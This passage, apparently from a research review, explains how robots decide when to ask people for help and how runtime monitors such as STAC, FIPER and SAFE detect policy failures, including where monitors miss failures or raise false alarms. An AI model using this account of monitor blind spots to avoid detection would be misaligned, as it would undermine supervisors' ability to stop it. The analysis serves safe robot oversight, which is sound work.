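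The paper's main claim is a 10 to 24% reduction in help compared with other robots that ask for it. The 14% reductions in the real-robot tests are in percentage points. A supervisor of the sorting robot would still have had to answer a question in 92% of attempts, although the researchers had deliberately made the task ambiguous.

The kitchen result is less favourable, since probably at least a third of the robot's questions were unnecessary. The robot asked for help in 67% of attempts, but Ren and colleagues drew the requests evenly from seven types, and at least four of those had a clear answer or accepted any reasonable one, as with "Bring me a Coke". The planner was PaLM-2L, a 2023 model, and a current one would probably ask less. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model that favoured the answer letters D and E, planning still met the target, but the help rate rose to 86%.

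### Assumptions behind the guarantee

KnowNo's 85% guarantee covers the choice of action, and it would extend to finished tasks only if the robot carried out every action faultlessly. In the kitchen test, the robot's skills worked about 86% of the time and 87% of its plans were correct. Multiplying these rates gives 75%, close to the 76% of tasks that the robot completed.

The text description also has to be right. If the object detector labels the metal bowl as plastic, the planner may have one obvious option and act on it. Ren and colleagues avoided part of this problem by not putting toys that the detector confused, such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, in the same scene. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption of correct labels for navigation. It applies conformal prediction to the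 map of labelled objects that a robot builds as it moves, so the robot can keep the required distance from each kind of object and complete its mission at a chosen success rate. The guarantee needs no model of the sensor's errors, but it covers routes rather than the meaning of a request.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) handles vague commands and uncertain perception in one planner. The planner treats the target as ambiguous when more than one object's probability of being the one the person meant is above a threshold. This rule resembles KnowNo's, but the developers choose the threshold, so the rule has no conformal guarantee.

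New situations must also resemble the calibration cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo's guarantee as "marginal" and dependent on exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases could swap places without changing the statistics. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen loses the guarantee when it moves to a family's home, and it can lose it even if it stays in the same kitchen. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds to detect faults, lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operators' behaviour as reasons such guarantees don't strictly hold in use.

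"Marginal" means that the success rate is an average over all kinds of request. Suppose 90% of requests are routine and 10% involve the stove. A robot that gets 97% of the routine requests and 27% of the stove requests right meets a 90% target overall. If the stove matters most, the developers need a separate calibration set for it, or a rule that the robot always asks before acting on a stove request.

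A robot may act on an ambiguous instruction without asking a question, so its supervisor can't take silence as a sign that the instruction was clear. In one kitchen case, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", but there were two drawers, and both a Coke and a Sprite on the counter. KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot went ahead, and this happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attributed the choice of drawer to the language model's bias towards top drawers. The attempt still counts as a success, because KnowNo's guarantee is about how often the robot does the right thing, including by a lucky guess.

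### When the person gives the wrong answer

KnowNo also assumes that people always answer correctly. The effect of dropping this assumption is easy to work out. The robot picks the wrong action if the correct option is missing from the set, which happens in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, or if it asks and the person answers wrongly. Let $a$ be the share of cases that prompt a question, and $h$ the probability that a person answers such a question correctly. Wrong answers then affect at most $a(1-h)$ of cases, so

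$$\text{success} \ge 1 - \varepsilon - a(1-h)$$

In the kitchen test, $\varepsilon$ was 0.15 and $a$ was 0.67. The guaranteed planning success would fall from 85% to about 82% if people answered 95% of the questions correctly, and to about 72% if they answered 80% correctly. For tasks with several steps, $a$ becomes the average number of questions per task. Assuming the sorting robot took one step per item, it asked about 1.7 questions per attempt, and its 75% guarantee would fall to about 66% if people answered 95% of them correctly.

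The person may answer wrongly because they haven't looked at the counter for a while or don't know which bowl is metal. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites earlier work on the concern that people may do worse when they must choose from a set that a machine provides. KnowNo partly addresses this with a "not listed" option, but the person sees that option only if the planner's confidence in it passed the threshold.

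By the same formula, a stricter target can backfire, because lowering $\varepsilon$ lets more options through, which raises $a$ and gives people more chances to be wrong.

### Training the planner to need fewer questions

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) keeps KnowNo's procedure but changes how the language model is trained. Ordinary training rewards the model for giving the correct action high confidence. *CoFineLLM* adds a penalty when both the correct action and its strongest rival pass the confidence threshold, because the robot then has to ask a person. This penalty doesn't apply when the correct action falls below the threshold, so the model first learns to include the correct action and then to exclude its rivals. The threshold changes as the model learns, so the software recalculates it regularly during training.

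The test used a small language model, Gemma3-1B, in a grid world with six actions such as "turn left" and "pick up". With a success target of 95%, the untrained model kept all six options at every step, so the robot always needed help. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7% of steps and the added penalty to 9.7%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training. With the penalty, the share of missions the robot completed without asking any questions rose from 41% to 50%, while overall success stayed at 98.7%.

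In these results, raising the target from 95% to 96% increased the share of steps that prompted a question from 9.7% to 13.3%, or 0.36 more questions on a ten-step mission. If people answer more than about 3% of those extra questions wrong, the stricter target lowers the guaranteed success rate.

Wang and colleagues then tested the planner on a different grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, without recalibrating. Success over 80 missions was still 98.1%. But the robot also needed less help there, and the new grid was smaller, so the missions were probably easier. A harder environment would better test whether the guarantee holds.

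### When a question is worth its cost

KnowNo applies the same threshold whether a mistake would leave a Coke in the wrong drawer or a metal bowl in the microwave. It also doesn't account for how much a question disrupts the person, who may be on the phone. Later work includes both the severity of a mistake and the disruption of a question in the decision to ask.

REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, estimates how much better the robot's next action would be if it had the answer. A language model lists several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the answer that each of these users would give, and scores the best action after each answer. If the exchange ends once the robot acts, the value of asking is

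$$V^{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[V^{\text{act}}(\text{belief after the answer})\big] - C_{\text{question}} - C_{\text{answer}}$$

and the robot asks only if this is higher than $V^{\text{act}}$, the value of acting now. Suppose a robot is making an omelette and gives even odds to cow's milk and oat milk. If the right milk is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, acting now is worth 0.5, and asking is worth 1 minus the cost. The robot should ask if the question costs less than 0.5. Now suppose that it's equally unsure which of two identical pans the person had in mind. The answer wouldn't improve the omelette, so the question is worth nothing. A robot that asked until its uncertainty was low would still bother her about the pan.

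Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR in a text-based household simulation where the robot cooks for a user with hidden preferences. When the researchers gave it some users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 59% of preferences for those users and 56% for new ones. Those rates were about 6 percentage points higher than those of a planner that always asked, and 13 to 15 points higher than those of a planner fine-tuned to ask, which asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched the planner that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. REVOIR did well for how few questions it asked, but it left over 40% of preferences unmet even in the best case, and a language model played the user.

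The value of a question also depends on whether a mistake can be corrected. In a separate test on ambiguous written questions, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while all the other methods needed more. A household robot could likewise put a cup in the most likely place and let the person object, but it should ask before pouring the milk away, because that can't be undone.

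General reasoning ability alone didn't lead the model to ask questions. Given an ordinary prompt that let it ask or answer, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check what the user meant. If robot planners behave the same way, giving them more time to think could make them less likely to ask.

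REVOIR gains this flexibility by giving up KnowNo's guarantee. Its values are a language model's estimates, so if the model doesn't include oat milk among the possibilities, REVOIR will not ask about it.

*Ask When It Pays* (2026) sets the penalty for a question by how much the answer reveals, rather than by how much of a person's time it takes. It does this because its robot is searching for a particular object, and detailed hints make the robot's navigation look better than it is. This is sensible in a benchmark of the robot's own ability, but in a home it could discourage the robot from asking one detailed question, which a busy supervisor would rather answer than several less detailed ones.

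### Asking after something has gone wrong

A robot that has dropped an object must also choose whether to guess the cause and try again or ask the person what went wrong. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) work out when asking is worthwhile, allowing for imperfect answers.

They measure costs in retries. A correct repair costs $C_r = 1$, a wrong one adds $C_w = 10$, and a question costs $C_a = 3$. The person names the right cause with probability $q_c = 0.80$, gives a useless answer with probability $q_v = 0.15$, and names a wrong cause with probability $q_w = 0.05$. If $p$ is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

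$$\text{act} = pC_r + (1-p)(C_w + C_r) = 11 - 10p$$

$$\text{ask} = C_a + q_cC_r + q_v(11-10p) + q_w(C_w+C_r) = 6 - 1.5p$$

Setting the two equal and simplifying gives the accuracy below which the robot should ask:

$$p^\star = \frac{q_c C_w - C_a}{(1-q_v)\,C_w} \approx 0.59$$

If a robot is right 40% of the time, its expected loss is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. If it is right 80% of the time, the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Raising the penalty for asking to 6 lowers the threshold, so that the robot should ask only if it is right less than 24% of the time. At a penalty of 8 or more, it should never ask.

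However expensive a wrong repair becomes, $p^\star$ never exceeds 0.80/0.85, or about 94%, because that is how often the person is right when she gives a definite answer. A robot more accurate than that gains nothing by asking her. When a wrong repair is very expensive, the robot should perhaps stop altogether, but the formula doesn't include that option.

Pathak and Krishna then gave this choice to six open vision-language models, using simulated failures whose causes the researchers had set. From camera images alone, none of the models diagnosed failed grasps more accurately than always guessing the most common cause would. Asking one question raised accuracy to 70 to 81% for the four models with usable data, about the same as the 80% reliability of the scripted answers.

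But the models were bad at deciding when to ask. Three of them asked almost every time, whatever the penalty for asking, and Llama-3.2 asked in only 19 to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low. Their apparent caution often depended on the order of the options in the prompt. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving the option "cannot be determined" from last to first reduced how often it was chosen from 78–100% to 0–6%. Stated confidence was also uninformative, since one model gave 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp and another gave 100.

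These models have only 7 to 16 billion parameters, and each test used only 35 or 36 failures per type, so the results may not apply to the strongest planners. They do support KnowNo's approach of basing the decision on measured performance rather than on a model's reported confidence. Pathak and Krishna likewise recommend using measured accuracy and stated costs in their own rule.

The scripted person normally answered in almost the same words as the robot's list of causes. When she answered more naturally, as in "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy after a question fell from 79% to 54% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano. Two other models still performed well with these answers. In the formula for human error, $h$ therefore has to include the robot's misinterpretations as well as the person's mistakes, because a good answer can still lead to the wrong repair.

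Sometimes the robot can learn what went wrong from its own sensors instead of asking a person. A simple classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from the forces at the wrist and gripper, while no classifier that used only camera images got above 55%. When Pathak and Krishna gave the vision-language models a ten-line text summary of the force data, four of the six did better than guessing the most common cause, though the best reached only 54%. If reading the force data counted as half a retry and asking a question counted as six or more, reading the force data was the best choice for four of the six models. A person watching through a camera might well have the same trouble as the image classifiers, although the study didn't test that.

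## Detecting failure while the robot is moving

A learned policy outputs one action chunk after another, without stopping for questions as a planner can, so a person or a program has to detect when the movement goes wrong. A runtime monitor is a program that helps with this. It computes a score from the policy's inputs, outputs or internal representations, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The robot can then stop, or a person can take over.

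A monitor can miss a failure or raise a false alarm in a run that would have succeeded. The detection rate is the share of failed runs in which an alarm sounds at any point, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which one does. The detection rate can overstate how useful a monitor is, since an alarm one second before the time limit counts as a detection even though it comes too late to help.

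### Comparing one action chunk with the next

Suppose a policy outputs 16 actions and the robot executes the first 8 before the policy outputs another 16. The last 8 actions of the old chunk and the first 8 of the new one cover the same moments. If the policy is handling the task well, the two predictions should roughly match. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses this overlap to build a monitor called STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency.

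STAC can't simply compare two chunks, because a generative policy may go left round a bottle in one sample and right in the next without anything being wrong. The computer therefore draws a whole batch of chunks each time and measures how far apart the two batches are. It adds up these distances from the start of the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big), \qquad t = jk$$

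Here $k$ is the number of actions the robot executes before replanning. The term $\bar\pi_{ik}$ is the overlapping part of the older batch, $\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}$ covers the same moments in the newer batch, and $\hat D$ is a statistical distance between them. Because the score is a running total, either slight jitter throughout a run or a single large change of plan can trigger an alarm.

The developers can set the threshold without any examples of failure. They record successful runs, compute each run's final score and take a high percentile of those scores, such as the 95th.

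In a simulated task where two mobile robots close a box, STAC detected 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successful runs. The policy closed 41% of the boxes with unfamiliar sizes, but three other monitors, which measured how much the scene differed from familiar ones, raised a false alarm in every one of those successes. A monitor that treats every unfamiliar scene as a failure is of little use with a policy chosen for its ability to handle them.

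### Steady movement towards the wrong result

STAC cannot detect a policy that outputs the same wrong plan every time. A robot may stall, drift away from the table or put an object in the wrong place while its successive chunks still match closely. When Agia and colleagues tested mainly on such failures, STAC's detection rate fell to 44%.

The full system, Sentinel (unrelated to the humanoid system of the same name), therefore runs a vision-language model alongside STAC. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It reasons about the robot's progress, then outputs "ok" or "failure". The video is necessary because GPT-4o, when given only a single image, classified every run in the box task as a failure, including the successful ones.

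An alarm from either part stops the robot. On the steady failures, the combination detected 93% but increased false alarms by 7%. Across all the tasks, Sentinel detected over 97% of failures. On a real robot that pushed a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures and GPT-4o caught 9. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

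GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer in 2024. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because steady failures usually develop slowly. A stalled robot does little damage in that time, but a robot steadily putting a metal bowl in the microwave could shut the door and turn on the power. Newer models may well answer faster, but they would still need enough video to tell slow progress from none.

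### Unfamiliar scenes and scattered actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when the scene is new and the robot is uncertain about what to do. Neither sign alone means failure, but the two together are more suspicious.

It measures unfamiliarity with two small neural networks that receive the policy's encoding of the camera image. One network has fixed random weights. The developers train the other to reproduce the first one's output on scenes from successful runs. The outputs nearly match on familiar scenes and diverge on new ones, so the distance between them serves as the score.

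To measure uncertainty about actions, FIPER samples a batch of chunks and computes their entropy, which is low when the samples fall into a few tight groups and high when they scatter. Variance would be misleading because it can be higher for tight groups than for scattered samples. If ten samples steer a hand round a bottle, five of them 9 cm to the left and five 9 cm to the right, the variance is 81 cm². If the samples instead spread evenly over the same range, including straight at the bottle, the variance is only 33 cm². Entropy, calculated with bins 2 cm wide, is correctly lower for the two tight groups (0.69) than for the even spread (2.30).

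FIPER sums each score over a short recent window so that one odd camera frame doesn't trigger an alarm. Römer and colleagues found that summing from the start of the run, as STAC does, detected failures much later. They concluded that such totals identify failed runs mainly because failed runs last longer.

FIPER was tested on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). The results depended heavily on the threshold and on whether one score or both had to cross it. The table gives the alarm time as a share of the maximum run length.

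| Rule for an alarm | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, separate percentile at each moment | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both scores, conformal band over the whole run | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both scores, one constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either score, one constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

Römer and colleagues chose the version in the top row as their main one because it gave the best balance of accuracy and early detection. But it interrupts about one successful run in three. Only 5% of successful runs may exceed its threshold at any given moment, but a single crossing at any point in the run triggers an alarm. The two conformal thresholds control the false-alarm rate for the whole run, but they miss far more failures.

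Requiring both scores to be high can only reduce false alarms. If one score alone would interrupt a share $a$ of successful runs and the other a share $b$, requiring both interrupts at most the smaller of the two, while accepting either can interrupt up to $a+b$. But requiring both can only increase missed failures, because FIPER misses any failure that leaves one of its scores low, such as a confident reach for the wrong cup in an unfamiliar kitchen.

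An alarm would help a supervisor more if it also showed what was unfamiliar. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) compare the policy's internal features with those from its training demonstrations, using a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from known examples. They can do this separately for the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state. If only the instruction is unfamiliar, the supervisor could try rewording it. She might check the lighting if a camera image is unfamiliar. The method ran up to about 50 times faster than comparing the outputs of two separately trained policies. Keller and colleagues stress that unfamiliarity doesn't imply failure, so these scores would still need something like FIPER's second condition to serve as alarms.

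### Reading the policy's internal features

STAC and FIPER sample many chunks at every decision, which takes fairly little computation for a small diffusion policy but a lot for a large VLA. Drawing ten samples instead of one slowed π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST, a version that outputs its actions as tokens, by 2.2. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) instead uses values from the VLA's last layer, which the model has already computed before it outputs an action. These values summarise the images, the instruction and the robot's state. When Gu and colleagues plotted them for π0-FAST, failing runs from different tasks landed in the same region. In one run that had been going well, the values moved into that region only after the robot dropped a pot.

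SAFE trains a probe, a network of only one or two layers, to turn these values into a failure score. The simpler of its two versions is

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

where $e_\tau$ is the list of values at step $\tau$, $g$ is the probe, and $\sigma$ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one. Unlike STAC and FIPER, the probe therefore needs recorded failures, but a person only has to label each run as a success or a failure. Running the probe takes less than a millisecond.

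The score rises during a run even when the run succeeds, so a fixed threshold would be too strict late in the run or too loose early on. SAFE therefore uses a threshold that changes with time, $\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at step $t$ and $h_t$ is a margin set by conformal prediction.

Gu and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), which doesn't depend on a particular threshold. ROC-AUC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. The table shows results on simulated tasks that were not in the probe's training data. LIBERO and SimplerEnv are sets of simulated manipulation tasks.

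| Monitor | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler probe | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 78.0 |
| Nearest stored features | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| STAC, ten samples | – | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| Least likely token | 53.8 | 69.4 | – | – | 61.6 |

The method with the second-best average stores the internal features of past runs and checks whether the current ones are closer to the successes or the failures, without training a probe. It beat SAFE on π0-FAST, and most of SAFE's four-point lead in the average comes from SimplerEnv. The policy's features evidently carry much of the information needed to detect failure, even without a trained probe. STAC was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Gu and colleagues gave it 10 samples per decision, while they note that its developers used 256.

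These averages may overstate the performance of a monitor that mostly recognises hard tasks. Keller and colleagues, who studied uncertainty scores, found that tests on LIBERO-10, the set of ten long tasks that Gu and colleagues also used, mainly measure how well a score identifies tasks that the training data covered poorly. They only weakly test whether the score predicts which attempts at the same task will fail. A supervisor usually needs that prediction, because she may already know that the robot is bad with drawers but not whether it is about to jam this one.

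Gu and colleagues' real-robot test largely avoids this problem. A Franka arm running π0-FAST did 13 tasks, and each task contributed 30 successful and 30 failed runs, so a detector could not predict the outcome just by recognising the task. With three tasks held out of training at a time, the simpler SAFE probe again had the highest ROC-AUC. Its alarms also made sense to people because they came when the policy had frozen or an object had slipped out of the gripper.

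### The dispute over token probabilities

OpenVLA and π0-FAST output their actions as tokens, the discrete units that language models use for text, and each token comes with a probability. Gu and colleagues found that using low token probabilities to detect failure hardly worked on OpenVLA. Four ways of reducing the probabilities to one number gave ROC-AUC values between 50 and 54 on new tasks, which is close to guessing.

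Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) report in *INSIGHT* that token probabilities can be used to generate useful requests for help. They fine-tuned π0-FAST to control an arm in a toy kitchen. For each token, their monitor computes four measures of uncertainty, including how improbable the token was and how widely probability is spread over the alternatives. A small transformer then uses these measures across all the tokens in a chunk of actions to decide whether the robot should ask for help instead of executing it. An expert labelled every chunk in the training runs by whether it contributed to the task.

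In familiar conditions, this monitor caught 78% of the chunks that needed help, and 80% of its requests were justified. A threshold on entropy alone caught 82%, but only 32% of its requests were justified.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Part of the difference comes from the policy. Even in Gu and colleagues' tests, the least likely token gave a ROC-AUC of 69 on π0-FAST, the policy that Karli and colleagues used. The rest probably comes from how each monitor used the probabilities. Gu and colleagues reduced each chunk's tokens to a single number without any training, and Karli and colleagues found that single numbers worked badly too. A single low probability may just mean that two grasps are equally good, but Karli and colleagues' transformer could learn from labelled examples which patterns of uncertainty precede trouble.

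Nobody has settled whether a trained sequence model would also work on OpenVLA, or whether it would beat a probe on the same policy's internal features. It can't work on π0, which generates movements by flow matching and has no action tokens.

INSIGHT also performed worse in new conditions. When Karli and colleagues moved the objects and added unfamiliar ones, the monitor caught 43% of the cases where help was needed, down from 78%. It still raised at least one alarm in 91% of failed runs, but also in roughly half of the successful ones. Even a low false-alarm rate per chunk can add up over a run. In a separate analysis of timing, the monitor triggered a help request at only 4.7% of steps in successful runs, or 0.71 requests per run.

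Labeling whole runs takes less work than labeling every chunk. A version trained on whole-run labels made only 0.12 help requests per successful run. But in failed runs its first request came after 7.9 steps on average, compared with 5.6 for the version trained on chunk labels, and in familiar conditions it caught only 19% of the chunks where the robot needed help.

### What the threshold guarantees

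STAC, SAFE and the conformal versions of FIPER come with a mathematical guarantee, and it is easy to read too much into it. If the developers choose a false-alarm cap $\delta$, then

$$P(\text{alarm at any time} \mid \text{successful run}) \le \delta$$

The guarantee follows from the ranking argument behind KnowNo's threshold, applied here to the scores of successful runs.

The formula limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia and colleagues acknowledge this and note that guaranteeing detection would require recorded failures as well as successes.

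Such a guarantee can come with many false alarms. Karli and colleagues set their single-number thresholds using examples that needed help, so that each threshold would miss at most 20% of them. In familiar conditions the entropy threshold met this target and caught 82%. But its published precision and accuracy imply that it also triggered requests for help on about 64% of the chunks that needed none. With a weak score, the only way to miss few failures is to raise an alarm most of the time. When the objects changed, the threshold caught 75%, below the 80% target. Even when the limit on missed failures holds, it covers only failures like the recorded ones, and a robot in a new home will probably fail in new ways.

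A low cap also requires many successful runs. With $M$ recorded successes, the strictest threshold the ranking argument can justify is the highest recorded score, and a new run exceeds it with a probability of up to $1/(M+1)$. To promise a cap of $\delta$, the developers therefore need

$$M \ge \frac{1}{\delta} - 1$$

A 5% cap needs at least 19 successful runs. Agia and colleagues had 10 for their real robot, enough to justify a cap of about 9%.

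As with KnowNo, the guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Gu and colleagues set SAFE's threshold on familiar tasks and used it on new ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover their detection results on the new tasks. Römer and colleagues set their thresholds to cap false alarms at between 1% and 10%, but the conformal versions raised false alarms in 13 to 16% of successful runs. Their tests deliberately included changed blocks, targets and starting positions, which probably explains much of the excess.

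The cap applies only to how often successful runs trigger alarms. How often an alarm is right also depends on how often the robot fails. Gu and colleagues write that when the score leaves the band, a failure can be declared with "nominal confidence $1-\alpha$", where $\alpha$ is their symbol for the cap. A supervisor might also misread this to mean that an alarm with a 5% cap is right 95% of the time.

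### Training the monitor on changed conditions

Developers can prepare a monitor for changed conditions by creating some of them in advance. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects to the table, changed the background and reworded the instructions, and ran the policy again under each change. They used these runs to train a SAFE probe and set its threshold. The tests used further changes, including new objects, new tasks, different lighting and different starting positions of the arm.

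| Measure | Policy (real arm) | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC, limited range | π0 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0 |
| ROC-AUC, limited range | π0-FAST | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0 |
| F1 | π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| F1 | π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The extra runs clearly helped. Rajaprakash and colleagues calculated the ROC-AUC from only nine thresholds, with caps from 0.1 to 0.9, which leaves out the ends of the curve. Their 0.38 therefore does not necessarily mean the detector was worse than guessing, as it would with a normal ROC-AUC. If those thresholds gave false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 0.6, for example, even a perfect detector would score only 0.5. Their values can be compared with each other to some extent, but not with the 78 that Gu and colleagues report.

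F1 combines the share of failures that a monitor detects with the share of its alarms that are real. On π0, a monitor that always raised an alarm would have had a higher F1 than every trained detector in the study. This is because F1 ignores successful runs in which the monitor correctly raises no alarm, and most of these runs failed (about 58%, as implied by the F1 of 0.73 for constant alarms). Constant alarms would be useless to a supervisor, so F1 is a poor measure of a monitor's usefulness. But the comparison also shows that the trained detectors missed many failures on π0, on average over the nine thresholds.

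Training in simulation should make such monitors easier to build. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a probe entirely in simulation and used a small set of real runs only to set its threshold. It detected failures on the real arm better than a probe that used only the small real set for both training and setting the threshold. They acknowledge that SAFECAST doesn't restore the conformal guarantee, and that it may still fail under changes that nobody thought to include. For example, adding plush toys and markers to the table prepares the monitor for clutter, but perhaps not for a wet floor.

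### How early the alarm comes

A supervisor needs about 0.9 seconds after an alarm to stop the robot, based on the round figures used earlier for human reaction time, connection delay and braking. A robot hand moving at half a metre a second travels 45 centimetres in that time. If the monitor stops the robot directly, the only delays are braking and a little computation, so the hand travels about 10 centimetres, but every false alarm also stops the robot.

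Monitors that read the policy's outputs or features are also delayed, because they get new evidence only when the policy processes a new observation. For the 25-action chunks described earlier, that happens every 0.83 seconds. A glass that slips just after a chunk begins will hit the floor before the monitor has anything new to evaluate.

SAFE's training labels also don't show when a failure began. If a robot works well for 20 seconds and then misses a grasp, the label marks all 20 good seconds as failure. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) addressed this by going through simulated runs frame by frame and marking when the robot first clearly went off course. They also marked recoveries, since some runs went wrong for a while but still succeeded.

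Such labels take a lot of work, so FailureSpot uses few of them. It first trains a probe on rough signals from the actions, namely how much successive chunks disagree and how large the movements are. A person then labels only the runs on which the probe is least certain, which came to 15% of the available runs. On new tasks with π0, FailureSpot distinguished failing moments from normal ones with a ROC-AUC of 90.5, compared with 76.6 for SAFE. With π0-FAST it scored 85.8 to STAC's 83.9, and with OpenVLA only 66.5, slightly below SAFE.

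At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot's average alarm time was earlier than the average time of failure. This is encouraging, but the average could combine very early alarms with late ones, and an early alarm in one run doesn't make up for a late one in another. All these tests were also in simulation, where objects don't slip exactly as they do on a real counter.

Ma and colleagues' results also show how much a monitor depends on its training tasks. When they used SAFE's simpler probe to separate whole runs of OpenVLA on new tasks, it scored only 54.5, while Gu and colleagues had reported 73.5. Ma and colleagues trained the probe on three of the ten tasks and Gu and colleagues on seven, which probably explains much of the gap.

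The policies also failed in different ways. π0 often repeated an unsuccessful grasp, π0-FAST swung about, and OpenVLA tended to stop moving. A monitor that measures disagreement between chunks is suited to detecting the swinging but can easily miss the repeated grasp. With π0, FailureSpot's rough signals alone did worse than guessing, probably because the combined signal treats large, inconsistent movements as evidence of failure, and a robot repeating the same grasp makes few of them. A developer who replaces the policy should therefore test the monitor again, even if the robot and its tasks stay the same.

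### How many alarms are real

Suppose a monitor detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successful runs. These are respectable figures by the standards of the studies above. If $p$ is the robot's failure rate, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 runs of three robots with the same monitor.

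| Failure rate | Failures | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 100 |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 4 | about 100 | 4% | 1 |

At a failure rate of 5%, 40 of 135 alarms are real. At 0.5%, only 4 of about 104 are. The monitor is equally good in all three rows, but as the robot improves, there are fewer failures to find and more successful runs to interrupt. Many of the tests above resemble the top row. Half of Gu and colleagues' real-robot runs were failures, as were half of Agia and colleagues' chair runs. A supervisor who knows a monitor only from such a test could be badly surprised by how many of its alarms are false on a reliable robot. How people respond to so many false alarms is a further problem.

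Whether the interruptions are worthwhile depends on how serious a failure would be. At a 5% failure rate, the supervisor deals with about 2.4 false alarms for each failure the monitor catches. At 0.5%, she deals with about 25. That is far too many if a failure means a misplaced cup, but it may be acceptable if the robot is carrying boiling water and a check takes a few seconds. Failure is less likely when the monitor stays silent, but it is still possible. At a 5% failure rate, 10 of the 865 runs without an alarm fail.

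At a failure rate of 0.5%, half of all alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% with no loss of detection. By the earlier formula, the developers would need at least 249 successful runs to guarantee that rate, but the studies by Agia and colleagues and by Römer and colleagues used 10 to 50 per task. With the stricter threshold, the detector would also miss more failures. FIPER's detection rate fell from 91% to 72% when its false-alarm rate fell from 35% to 16%.

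A second check could remove many false alarms more easily. The robot might pause at the first alarm while a slower monitor, such as a vision-language model, checks the video. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were independent, the two together would confirm alarms in 64% of failed runs and 1% of successful ones. At a failure rate of 0.5%, about 3 of 13 confirmed alarms would then be real, compared with 4 of 104 before. Real monitors' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since an unfamiliar kitchen could cause errors in both, so the gain would probably be smaller.

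## How well people notice, judge and take over

An alarm prevents nothing unless somebody responds to it well. The supervisor has to be paying attention, notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene, and then intervene competently and in time. If each probability assumes that the earlier stages went right, the chance that she prevents a given failure is

$$P = p_{\text{attend}} \times p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{understand}} \times p_{\text{decide}} \times p_{\text{act}}$$

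The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so a better joystick doesn't help while the supervisor is reading her phone. Most of the evidence on these five factors comes from laboratories, control rooms and vehicles, and only a little comes from robots that run on learned policies.

### Attending

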